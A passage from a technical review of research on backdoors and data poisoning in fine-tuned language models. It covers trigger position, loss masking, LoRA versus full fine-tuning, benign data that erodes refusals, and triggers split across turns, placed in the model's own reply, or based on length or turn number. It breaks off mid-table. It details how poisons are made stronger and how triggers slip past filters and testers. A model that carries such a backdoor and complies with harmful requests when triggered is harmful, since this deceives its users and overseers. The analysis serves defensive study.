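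Sun and colleagues call the mechanism "position-dependent dilution". Another possible explanation is that restricting the word's position makes it easier to predict. If the word can begin anywhere in a 1,300-token answer, the model has to learn a very small chance of producing it at each position. Restricting the word to the first fifth leaves about 260 possible starting positions and makes the average chance at each five times as high. This would explain why placing the word in the last fifth also helped. The fine-tuned models learned the position along with the word. In long answers, the first mention of "1997" came on average 23% of the way through after training on early placement, and 70% of the way through after training on late placement. Predictability alone would not explain why the start worked better than the end in long answers, and Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation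 separately.

They also cite how often "1997" appeared in successful answers with free placement as evidence for dilution. It appeared 10.8 times per 1,000 words in the short answers and 3.5 times in the long ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rate would fall with length even if the poison worked equally well. A single mention in a 100-word answer is already ten per 1,000 words.

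The position results come from one model and one sample of the training data. When Sun and colleagues repeated other experiments with three samples, the standard error for each setting was typically about 5 points, though a few settings varied much more. Gains of 30 or 40 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but the 12-point gap between the start and end of the long "Guatemala" answers could be. If the gains hold for other models, a contributor could make a poison much stronger without adding an example or a mention.

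### Where the trigger sits in the prompt

Earlier research on position studied the trigger in the prompt, not the planted behaviour in the answer. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, used FLAN-T5-small, a model with only 80 million parameters, to label short film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted a neutral three-word phrase into 5% of the positive reviews and left the labels unchanged. They measured how often the phrase made the model call a negative review positive.

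The attack worked 99.2% of the time when the phrase came at the end of the review, 93.2% when it came at the start, 84.9% when it followed the tenth word, and 63.8% when its position was random. A model trained without the poison made the same mistake about 10% of the time.

Much of this difference came from broken sentences, since a phrase inserted after the tenth word usually interrupts a sentence and reads like an error. When Raghuram and colleagues moved the phrase to the nearest sentence boundary, the success rate on the short reviews rose to 97.4% for random positions and 98.9% for the fixed one, so position hardly mattered once the sentences were intact.

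Position still mattered on a different set of full-length film reviews, where a phrase worked 72.9% of the time at the end and 23.1% at a random sentence boundary. A phrase in the middle of a long review may work less often because it has more text around it, but these reviews also came from a source the model had not trained on.

A trigger phrase can work in a different position from the one it had in training. A model that had seen the phrase after the tenth word responded to it more often at the end of a review (96.6%) than in its original place (84.9%), but a model that had seen it only at the end responded to it in random positions 35.2% of the time. A tester who inserts suspicious phrases in only one place could therefore miss a backdoor.

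Placing a trigger at the end may help partly for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues planted their instruction through a chat template, without any training. They also found that, in a 70-billion-parameter model, a trigger worked best at the end of a sentence and worst in the middle.

### Counting the prompt in the loss

Raghuram and colleagues varied the prompt, which the model processes whether or not the loss includes it. Sun and colleagues normally computed the loss only on the answer, but they also tested computing it on the prompt and answer together. With the same poisoned examples, this lowered the average success rate across the three models they tested from 38.6% to 17.7%.

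| Model | Answer only | Whole sequence | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% | 88% |

Dilution explains this result better than it explains the effect of length. In the example with 1,000 clean answers of 50 tokens, suppose every prompt takes 130 tokens. Counting the prompts adds 131,300 tokens to the loss, and all but 1,300 of them belong to clean examples. The total rises from 51,300 to 182,600 tokens, so the share held by the 20 planted tokens falls by nearly three quarters. Sun and colleagues give the same explanation, saying that much of the training goes to predicting ordinary instructions and less to the ten poisoned answers.

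However, the arithmetic can't explain why the three models responded so differently. They trained on essentially the same text, so the planted share fell by about the same amount in each, yet the attack's success rate fell by a fifth on Gemma and almost to zero on Qwen. A developer using another model could not know in advance whether it would respond more like Gemma or Qwen.

The change is a very easy defence to apply. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a single setting makes the company's fine-tuning tool, which Sun and colleagues used, compute the loss on the full sequence for records stored as a prompt and a completion. The tool's default mask depends on how the records are stored, so a dataset's storage format could determine how well a poison works, even if the text is identical and the developer never thinks about the mask.

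Including prompt tokens in the loss might make the model worse at its job, but some evidence suggests that giving them a moderate weight would not. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) tested different weights for prompt and answer tokens on five models and three datasets. The best models came from a low to moderate weight on the prompt and a moderate to high weight on the answer. In the loss formula, this means setting $w_t$ for prompt tokens between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues tested only 0 and 1, so it isn't known how much protection an intermediate weight would give. Even with a prompt weight of 1, the poison succeeded 17.7% of the time on average.

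Prompt length may affect a poison's strength even when the prompt is not in the loss. Across four writing tasks, the success rate was 38.8% where the input averaged 3 words, 22.0% at 35 words, 12.3% at 56 words and 17.1% at 126 words. But the tasks with longer inputs also allowed less freedom. A poem written from a title can be about almost anything, while a story based on a list of facts has to include them. When Sun and colleagues had another model rate how much freedom each task allowed, the ratings predicted the success rate exactly as well as input length did. Four tasks are too few to separate the two explanations.

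### LoRA and full fine-tuning

One of the larger gaps in *PoisonForge* came from a choice that has nothing to do with the form of the data. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Sun and colleagues used in all their other experiments, leaves the original numbers alone and learns a small correction to some or all of the model's weight matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

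Here *W* is an original matrix, *A* and *B* are the two small matrices that training adjusts, *r* is the rank, which sets their size, and α is a scaling constant. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 64, which Sun and colleagues used, *A* and *B* together have about 524,000, or 3% as many. LoRA therefore needs much less memory, which is why many developers use it.

With LoRA, the poison succeeded 43.1% of the time on average across three models, compared with 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues again suggest that dilution explains the gap. In their account, full fine-tuning spreads the changes over the whole model, while LoRA concentrates them in a small part of the space of possible corrections, where ten examples keep more of their influence.

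The two methods also used different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The rate was 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning. This tenfold difference is in line with *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, which found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. But the best rates for a whole dataset may not teach ten unusual examples equally well under both methods, and Sun and colleagues tried only one rate for each. They also don't report how well either method learned the 20 clean tasks. If full fine-tuning learned those tasks less thoroughly too, the low success rate would only show that it learned less of everything.

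Thinking Machines also found that, with well-chosen settings, LoRA and full fine-tuning learn small and medium-sized datasets equally well, so a ninefold gap is surprising. *Learning Rate Matters*, which retested nine variants of LoRA, warns that researchers have often reported advantages for one variant over another after trying only a narrow range of training settings. A comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning could mislead for the same reason.

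Other experiments found the opposite, with full fine-tuning more vulnerable than LoRA. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) planted three backdoors with explicit triggers in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The backdoors succeeded 90.9%, 92.9% and 86.9% of the time after full fine-tuning, and 84.8%, 88.9% and 84.8% after LoRA. The differences are small but consistent across all three backdoors. *SCOUT* (2025) reports the same pattern in text classifiers, where full fine-tuning improved ordinary accuracy by 6.3 points on average and also made backdoors more effective.

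The learning rates do not explain the disagreement. Liang and colleagues, who tested text classifiers, also gave LoRA a rate ten times higher, and LoRA still resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning on most datasets. Rank may be part of the explanation, since they used a rank of 8 by default and found that higher ranks weakened LoRA's resistance. The poisons also differed, because theirs linked a distinctive string to a behaviour, while those in *PoisonForge* linked a type of request to a word. Full fine-tuning may learn the first kind of link easily from a few examples and the second kind poorly, but nobody has compared the two poisons under the same settings. A developer who switched to full fine-tuning for safety might therefore be better protected against poisons tied to a type of request but more vulnerable to those triggered by a distinctive string.

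## Can harmless examples weaken safety through their form?

The poisons described so far all carried an unwanted behaviour, such as bad advice or an out-of-place word. Fine-tuning can also do damage even when every example is harmless. Before releasing a chat model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning on ordinary data can undo part of that training.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained both models for one pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

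| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training on helpful answers might favour helpfulness over refusal. Neither explanation involves the form of the examples. The idea that form matters came from later attempts to identify which examples weaken safety most.

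### Lists and mathematics

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) removed openly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly and ranked the rest by their similarity to known harmful examples. They measured similarity either in the model's activations or in the change each example would make to the model's weights. They then trained copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples each.

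After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, the model fulfilled 13.0% of 520 harmful requests. With the 100 top-ranked examples instead, it fulfilled 66.5% or 71.0%, depending on the ranking method, similar to the 65.8% from 100 openly harmful examples. With the bottom 100 in the ranking by weight changes, it fulfilled 3.8%, so a developer could use such a ranking to choose safer training data.

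Many of the top examples had distinctive formats. With the activation ranking, all the top Alpaca answers were lists or bullet points. In one version of the other ranking, 45 of the top 100 examples asked for a list, and in another version, 32 were mathematics or unit conversions. To test the formats directly, He and colleagues trained the model on randomly chosen examples of each format. They also rewrote the answers of the random examples as lists.

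| 100 training examples from Alpaca | Harmful requests fulfilled | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Lists | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |

The last row is the best test of form, because the questions stayed the same and the rewriting could be as slight as putting "1." at the start of an answer. He and colleagues say that the rewriting doubled the success rate, but in their figures the rate more than quadrupled, while the average harmfulness score roughly doubled, from 1.6 to 3.4.

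The rewritten answers also weakened safety more than genuine lists did. Starting an answer with "1." is normal when a user asks for three picnic ideas, but strange when the user asks for the capital of France. The mismatch between request and answer may therefore matter more than the list format itself, although the two groups of examples also differed in content.

Studies have not consistently reproduced the mathematics result. He and colleagues found that 100 random problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, raised the rate from 0% to 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested eight newer models and found that Alpaca weakened refusals in all of them, but GSM8K clearly did so only in OLMo-2-13B. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports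 a substantial loss of safety after GSM8K training in Llama-3.1-8B, which kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' tests. Mathematical format alone cannot explain results that differ this much between models and training set-ups.

### Very short answers

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, ranked harmless examples by how strongly each would change the model, without comparing them to harmful ones. Over 90% of the outliers, the examples with unusually strong effects, had exceptionally short answers.

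To test the effect of answer length alone, the researchers picked examples at random within each length group and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 at a time. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens made the model much more harmful, but this test covered only one of the 11 categories of harmful request. The model also became less useful. After training on one-token answers, it replied to harmful requests with a single word, which limits the practical harm.

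Harmless examples can do severe damage without being short. When Guan and colleagues adjusted the ranking to favour longer answers, the selected examples were more damaging than the short ones. On the five-point scale, the average harmfulness score was 3.47 with the selected Alpaca examples and 3.71 with those from Dolly, compared with 1.13 and 1.21 for random examples.

Short answers do not always weaken safety, either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, sorted Dolly examples by answer length and trained Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000. The model trained on the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens, had the lowest rate of harmful answers, 1.82%. Across the five groups, length had no consistent relationship with harm. Some of the disagreement with Guan and colleagues may come from the scoring, since a safety classifier has little to flag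 in a three-token answer. The two experiments also used different models and amounts of data.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain why short answers so often rank high. The loss for one example is usually the average over the tokens of its answer. The first token is hard to predict because an answer can begin in many ways. In a short answer, the closing marker is also hard to predict, because the model assigns a high probability to more text. If each hard token has a loss of 6 and every other token a loss of 1, a four-token answer averages (6 + 6 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3.5, while a 100-token answer in which only the first token is hard averages (6 + 99)/100 = 1.05. The short example would change the model more, and so ranks higher, even if the change has nothing to do with safety. Averaging dilutes the effect of a planted word in a long answer in the same way.

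### Why the opening of an answer matters

Lists and short answers could both weaken safety by changing how the model begins its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to their harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

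They also compared the two models' predictions at each position of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_k(v)\log\frac{p_k(v)}{q_k(v)}$$

$p_k(v)$ is the probability that the chat model gives to token $v$ at position $k$, and $q_k(v)$ is the base model's probability for the same token. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "I" and "The". If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. If both models give the same probabilities, it is 0. In the real models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. If a model's refusals depend on its opening words, a small change in how it starts a response could stop it from refusing.

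Qi, Panda and colleagues then fine-tuned the chat model and measured each token's loss and its gradient, which shows how strongly the token changes the weights. Both were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. However, all 100 training examples were openly harmful, so their opening words directly replaced refusals. The experiment doesn't show that a harmless list or one-word answer has the same effect. Luxi He and colleagues only conjectured that it might.

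Cao and colleagues provide evidence from harmless data. They fitted a linear probe on each original model. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first word.

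In every fine-tuned model, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests at the end of the request as well as it had before fine-tuning. At the end of the template, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, while the others kept 87%. The harmful requests that a model fulfilled had also moved furthest towards the harmless side.

Fine-tuning had therefore preserved the information that a request was harmful but changed the activations from which the answer starts. This supports the first-token account, although Cao and colleagues did not test whether the change caused the loss of refusals. It also counts against general forgetting as the explanation. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) provides further evidence against forgetting: fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised a safety-trained Llama 3 model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 59.6%,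 but its other skills declined much less.

If unexpected openings weaken safety, training a model on its own answers should be safer. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly and then trained it on those answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the original answers. But a model's own answers match its usual content, length and layout as well as its usual opening words, so the experiment can't show which of these protected it.

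### Scoring the risk of each example

Length and layout are unreliable signs of danger, so a developer might prefer to measure each example's effect directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recorded how a model's weights change when it trains on safety data and when it trains on harmful data. During ordinary fine-tuning, the weights drifted steadily in the harmful direction and hardly moved in the safe one. The researchers scored each example's risk by how much more one training step on it moves the weights in the harmful direction than in the safe one. They scaled all the steps to the same size so that short answers wouldn't score highly just because they produce large gradients.

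They sorted Dolly by this score and trained Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest:

| Share of harmful answers after training | Riskiest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With scaling | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Without scaling | 13.1% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 16.9% | 0.6% |

Without scaling, the answers ranked riskiest averaged only 12 tokens, and the ranking no longer predicted the damage. The earlier method by Guan and colleagues failed a similar test, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, again with Qwen3-8B. The examples it ranked riskiest led to 2.9% harmful answers, compared with 25.8% for those it ranked safest.

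The new score ordered the groups correctly in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and harmful reference data. This somewhat overstates its reliability, because the researchers sometimes changed the model state from which they computed the scores when their first choice gave inconsistent predictions. A developer with new data would have no such results to guide the choice. Scores computed on an 8-billion-parameter model also separated riskier from safer data for a 32-billion-parameter model, with rates from 28.9% down to 2.0%.

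A high score can help a developer remove dangerous examples. But it does not show whether an example's subject, layout or opening caused the risk, so it does not measure how much form matters.

### Identical answers, different damage

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmless examples and reworded each request in four ways, without changing the content or form of the answers. The requests remained harmless, but Llama-3.1-8B was more likely to refuse each version than the one before. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each version and scored each copy's responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

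| Version of the harmless requests | Refused before training | Harmfulness score after training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 1.07 |
| Second | 18% | 1.62 |
| Third | 49% | 1.72 |
| Fourth | 88% | 2.03 |

The original requests gave a score of 1.00. Harm rose with the number of refusals that training replaced with answers. The answers' length, layout and opening words can't explain this increase, because they stayed the same throughout. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern clarifies the explanation based on first tokens. The harm an opening does may depend on how far it departs from what the model would otherwise have said, rather than on how abrupt it looks. Even an ordinary opening may therefore do a lot of harm if it replaces a refusal.

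The form of the requests still mattered in another experiment by the same researchers. They took harmless requests and added the same words, which tend to provoke refusals, either as a block at the end or scattered through the text. Before training, the model refused 94% of the requests with a block and 91% of those with scattered words. The share of harmful requests it answered without a refusal phrase was 5% after training on the requests with a block and 69% after training on those with scattered words. Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest that when the block is always in the same place, the model can learn the narrow rule of ignoring it, which leaves its other refusals intact.

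They also tested the 100 most damaging Alpaca examples from He and colleagues. Training on these raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness score on a standard set of harmful requests to 1.59, compared with 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca data. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 1.04 and 1.00. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of the requests in these examples, so training on them replaced few refusals. The strong effect in Llama 2 may depend on that model or on how He and colleagues trained it.

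Format can still affect which harmful requests a newer model fulfils. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) reworded 1,000 harmless requests to ask for a list or a poem and generated matching answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each style and tested it on 2,134 harmful requests in several styles. The model fulfilled many more harmful requests when their style matched its training data. It made little difference whether the phrase asking for the style came first or last. Mixing in requests without a style reduced the effect.

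This resembles the earlier finding that misalignment appears most on prompts close to the training data. It may also explain part of the list result in Llama 2, because many standard harmful test requests ask for lists. Xiao and colleagues found that 32 of 36 models fulfilled such requests more often in their original wording than when reduced to just their harmful subject.

### Accidental erosion and deliberate attacks

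In most of these cases a developer would weaken the model by accident, using a legitimate dataset whose examples nobody chose to damage refusals. The developer can detect the problem by repeating a safety test after fine-tuning, because the loss of refusals usually needs no trigger. If the loss depends on style, as Xiao and colleagues found, the test should include requests in the style of the training data. Developers can also limit the damage by changing the prompts they use in training.

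Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned in 2023 that an attacker might seek out the harmless data that weakens safety most. Filters for harmful content would probably miss such data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged none of the top 100 Alpaca examples and none of the reworded examples in the main dataset that Wang, Hu and colleagues built.

A customer of a fine-tuning service controls the whole dataset, so experiments with 100 selected examples apply directly to that case. A contributor to someone else's dataset usually controls only a small part of it. When 10% of a set of 1,000 examples came from the reworded data, the model answered 11% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 94% when all the examples were reworded. Most of the increase came after the reworded share passed 70%. By contrast, the poem poison in *PoisonForge* worked with about 1% of the examples. Guan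 and colleagues report that their selected examples remained effective in a data-poisoning setting, but the results with reworded data suggest that someone who contributes only a small share would often struggle to weaken refusals this way.

Random variation also makes it hard to tell whether a contributor caused a loss of safety. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Dolly several times, changing only the random seed, and the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Cao and colleagues found differences of up to 26 points between seeds. A developer who suspects a group of examples would need to train several models with them and several without before blaming those examples.

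## Can the structure of a conversation act as a trigger?

A backdoor, unlike a general loss of refusals, can depend on a condition that spans several messages of a chat. The first multi-turn triggers combined particular topics or words with their positions in the conversation. In 2026, researchers built triggers from length or turn number alone.

### Triggers split across turns

Hao and colleagues used two topics as a trigger. Their models learned to answer a harmful question on one topic only if the user had raised the other in an earlier message. In one version both topics were crimes, and in the other the earlier topic was banking. The training set held 2,000 poisoned conversations and more than 20,000 clean ones. Some of the clean conversations paired just one of the topics with a safe answer, which taught the models to give harmful answers only when both topics had appeared.

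The poisoned version of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, showed the planted behaviour in 94% of test conversations with both crimes and 93% of those that began with banking. When trained only on the clean conversations, the model did so in 12% and 3%. When only one topic came up, the poisoned model refused 96% of harmful questions, about as many as the clean model. Further fine-tuning on 20,000 clean conversations lowered the 94% and 93% rates only to 72% and 71%. Each rate comes from 100 test conversations, so differences of a few points mean little.

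Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, used words instead of topics. They put one word in the user's first message and another in the second, and replaced the second reply with a polite refusal to help. They also added each word on its own to other conversations, whose replies they left alone. With nonsense words as triggers, the models refused this often:

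| Words in the conversation | Mistral-7B, 5% poisoned | Llama-3-8B, 5% poisoned | Llama-3-8B, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 99.1% | 75.0% | 99.7% |
| First only | 3.0% | 38.3% | 16.7% |
| Second only | 0.9% | 37.8% | 8.2% |
| Neither | 0.0% | 35.5% | 3.9% |

Mistral learned the combination almost perfectly. At the same poisoning rate, Llama 3 refused 35.5% of conversations that contained neither word, so a single word did not cause most of the refusals that followed it. Llama 3 needed four times as much poisoned data to learn the combination well.

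The attacker altered more data than the 5% figure suggests, because that figure leaves out the conversations with only one of the words. The training set held about 100,000 conversations, so 5% is roughly 5,000, compared with ten for the poem poison in *PoisonForge*.

Tong and colleagues then rearranged the trigger words to test how much position mattered. In Mistral, with two first names as the trigger and 5% of the data poisoned, the success rate was 97.6%. It was 98.4% when the names swapped places, but fell to 54.4% when the second name moved from the second message to the third. Repeating the first name in both messages almost never worked (0.2%). The model had learned to respond to two particular names in either order, so the trigger depended mainly on content. Tong and colleagues call the trigger invariant to position, which fits the result for swapping the names much better than the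 result for moving one. With nonsense words as the trigger, even swapping them cut the success rate from 99.1% to 69.8%.

### Why checks of single messages miss a combination

Suppose the kitchenware shop's model answers in German only if the customer's first message contains the name Michael and the second contains the word "refund". A filter that checks one message at a time has no reason to flag either, because both words are common. A tester who tries 500 candidate words one at a time in clean conversations also misses the trigger. Trying every pair across the two messages would take 500 × 500 = 250,000 tests, and more if the words can appear in later messages.

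Tong and colleagues tested two existing defences on their poisoned models. ONION deletes words to which a small language model assigns a low probability. With 5% of Mistral's data poisoned, it cut the attack's success rate to 1.7% for nonsense words, but only to 54.6% for names, which look natural. Backdoor Keyword Identification looks for words with an unusually strong influence on the model's activations. It left the success rate at about 99% for both kinds of trigger.

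Tong and colleagues attribute the second failure to each word having little influence on its own. That explains why adding one word to a clean conversation reveals nothing. But in a conversation that already contains both words, deleting either should bring back the normal answer. A tool that deleted one word at a time from the whole conversation and compared the replies could still find the trigger. The difficulty is the time this would take, since Tong and colleagues found that cleaning the training data with either existing tool would take about six times as long as the fine-tuning.

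Their own defence works while the model writes its answer. From the final layer's prediction for each token, it subtracts the prediction of an intermediate layer, chosen from the last eight. This penalises tokens that the intermediate layer already favoured, which should include the planted answer if the backdoor has taken effect by that layer. The defence lowered attack success rates on Mistral to between 0.4% and 31.5%, but made answers to ordinary questions slightly worse. The correction fades quickly after the first tokens, so it probably works better against a planted refusal, which begins with the first words of the answer, than against a planted word that comes later.

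### A trigger in the model's own reply

A trigger can also appear in the system prompt or in the model's earlier replies. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to treat an ordinary word in their own replies as a trigger. The user asks an innocuous question that leads the model to use the word in its first reply. The model then complies with a harmful request in the next turn, although neither of the user's messages contains the word.

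The researchers trained four models on sets of 1,000 conversations. In each poisoned conversation, the first reply contained the word and the second complied with a harmful request. Matched conversations had a first reply without the word and ended in a refusal. With 5% of the data poisoned, the models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests once the word had appeared.

These rates leave out the attempts in which the word never appeared. With 5% poisoning, the test questions produced it only 22% to 60% of the time. Llama 2 used it in 60% of conversations and complied in 93.75% of those, so the attack worked in about 56% of all attempts. Zhang and colleagues still treat 93.75% as the overall success rate, because other questions produced the word almost every time.

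Some models seem to have learned to respond to the subject of the first exchange as well as to the word. At 5% poisoning, Gemma refused 99% of harmful requests after an unrelated first exchange, but only 83% after a question meant to draw out the word, even though its first reply had not contained the word. Llama 2 showed a smaller gap, and DeepSeek-R1 showed none.

The trigger condition combines content (the word) with form (its position in an earlier reply). The main controls remove the word instead of moving it to a user's message, so they don't show how much the model relies on position. The position does help protect the backdoor from defences that clean or test the user's input, because that input contains no trigger. Three such methods left the success rate at 71% or higher. But every test used a two-turn conversation, and the backdoor might weaken if other exchanges separated the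 word from the request.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the trigger's effect inside Llama 2. They compared 100 pairs of conversations that differed in one word of the first reply. In 95 pairs, the trigger word reduced the model's activation along a direction associated with refusal. The average activation fell from 71.0 to 67.9, or about 4%. They present this as direct proof that the word suppresses refusal, but they didn't test whether reversing the shift would restore refusal, so the shift could accompany compliance without causing it.

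### From length to turn number

A trigger can be based on the length of a text and require no particular word. To poison models that classify short texts, Wen and colleagues gave a fixed label to training examples of a chosen length. With 90 poisoned examples, the models assigned that label to 91.4% of the test texts that met the length condition. An unpoisoned model assigned it about 25% of the time.

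To find out what the backdoor responded to, the researchers took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the trigger length of 90, and changed the position number that the model receives with each token. When they added the same amount to every number, the model still chose the planted label at its normal rate of 24.2%. Doubling the gaps between the numbers raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The words were the same throughout, so the backdoor depended on the apparent distance between tokens.

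An ordinary chat can grow long enough to set off a length trigger without help from an attacker. Wen and colleagues trained a model to add an unwanted tool call, an instruction to outside software, once a conversation grew long. In simulated conversations, it did so in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and 78% of trials above 700. A customer who pastes in a long email can pass 700 tokens with one message, so length isn't the same as the number of turns.

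Lu and colleagues used the turn number as the trigger. They joined shorter dialogues into conversations of 2 to 15 turns and trained four open models to output a fixed sentence from the ninth reply onward. The models produced the sentence on 98.10% of those turns on average, and behaved normally on 99.96% of earlier turns. On two other collections of conversations, the averages were 91.73% and 98.95%, so the backdoor did not depend on quirks of the joined dialogues.

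"Normally" here means only that the fixed sentence did not appear. When GPT-4 rated the earlier replies on a ten-point scale, three of the four poisoned models scored 0.26 to 0.50 points lower than their clean versions, and the fourth scored 0.49 points higher.

Later turns usually come with more text, so the models might have learned length after all. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues varied the length of the conversation before the ninth turn, and also tested long conversations that had reached only the eighth. They did this with one model, a version of DeepSeek-R1:

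| Turn | Earlier conversation | Average tokens | Success rate | Normal behaviour on non-target turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Short | 1,842 | 96.90% | 99.98% |
| 9 | Medium | 2,975 | 98.60% | 99.88% |
| 9 | Long | 3,885 | 97.00% | 99.86% |
| 8 | Long | 3,842 | not applicable | 99.84% |

A length threshold cannot explain these results. Any threshold low enough to activate the backdoor at about 1,800 tokens would also activate it at 3,800, yet the model almost never gave the planted sentence in the long eight-turn conversations. Those conversations are also a demanding control because they are only one turn away from the trigger. The backdoor therefore depends on the conversation's structure, although the test doesn't show whether it depends on the number of role markers, messages or something else that increases by one each turn.

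A turn trigger is easier to find than a secret word in that a tester doesn't have to guess anything. Anyone who continues for nine turns will almost certainly see the fixed sentence. Lu and colleagues argue that testers often stop earlier because long conversations take more resources to run and inspect.

A subtler behaviour would be harder to notice. In another experiment, the models answered normally for eight turns and then gave only one-sentence replies. These replies were still relevant to the question, but GPT-4 rated them 1.9 to 3.3 points lower than the clean models' replies. A tester might attribute the change to the length of the conversation.

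### Whether stored data alone could plant a turn trigger

The main limit of this result is that the current version of the paper assumes tampered training code, not poisoned data. The January 2026 abstract by Lu and colleagues instead described attackers who distribute already poisoned models, and reported an average success rate of 99.52%. Such attackers can also control the training, so neither version covers a contributor who can only submit conversations.

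A follow-up test by Lu and colleagues gives some idea of what a contributor might achieve. The altered code trains the model to give the planted sentence on late turns and normal replies on early ones, which a dataset could also do. The code also directly penalises planted sentences on early turns. When they removed this penalty, the success rate on Qwen3-4B stayed above 99%, but normal behaviour on early turns fell from 99.99% to 97.44%.

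That is a false activation rate of 2.56% per reply. If replies were independent, the planted sentence would appear in the first eight replies of about 19% of conversations. When the researchers also stopped training on the normal early replies, the model behaved normally on only 5.61% of early turns. The behaviour therefore stays confined to later turns mainly because the model is trained on clean early replies, which a contributor could supply. The comparison is imperfect because the code still included another adjustment meant to make the backdoor last, and it replaced every late reply in the training set.

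A contributor's poisoned examples would usually have to compete with other people's long conversations, in which the late replies are normal. Wen and colleagues measured this kind of conflict for length triggers. After they added 100 clean examples that met the length condition, a minimum-length trigger still worked 94.9% of the time, but the success rate of an exact-length trigger fell to 78.1%. A trigger for every turn after the eighth resembles the minimum-length condition and might be similarly robust. Conversations that long may also be uncommon in ordinary datasets. Lu and colleagues had to join dialogues because their source contained mostly short ones.

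The training software could remove the poison by accident. Even the short ninth-turn conversations in the context test averaged 1,842 tokens, while Hugging Face's fine-tuning tool has a default limit of 1,024, so it would usually discard the ninth reply before training. A poisoned reply at an earlier turn would be discarded less often, but testers would also reach that turn sooner.

The length experiments show that poisoned data alone can plant a purely structural trigger. Conversations tend to get longer with each turn, so a contributor who only wanted the behaviour to appear late could use length as the trigger instead of the turn number. No one has tested whether a contributor could plant a trigger as precise as "the ninth turn but not the eighth".

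### Defences against the turn trigger

Lu and colleagues tested defences that clean the user's messages, change the model's weights or change the chat template. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the four models:

| Defence | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
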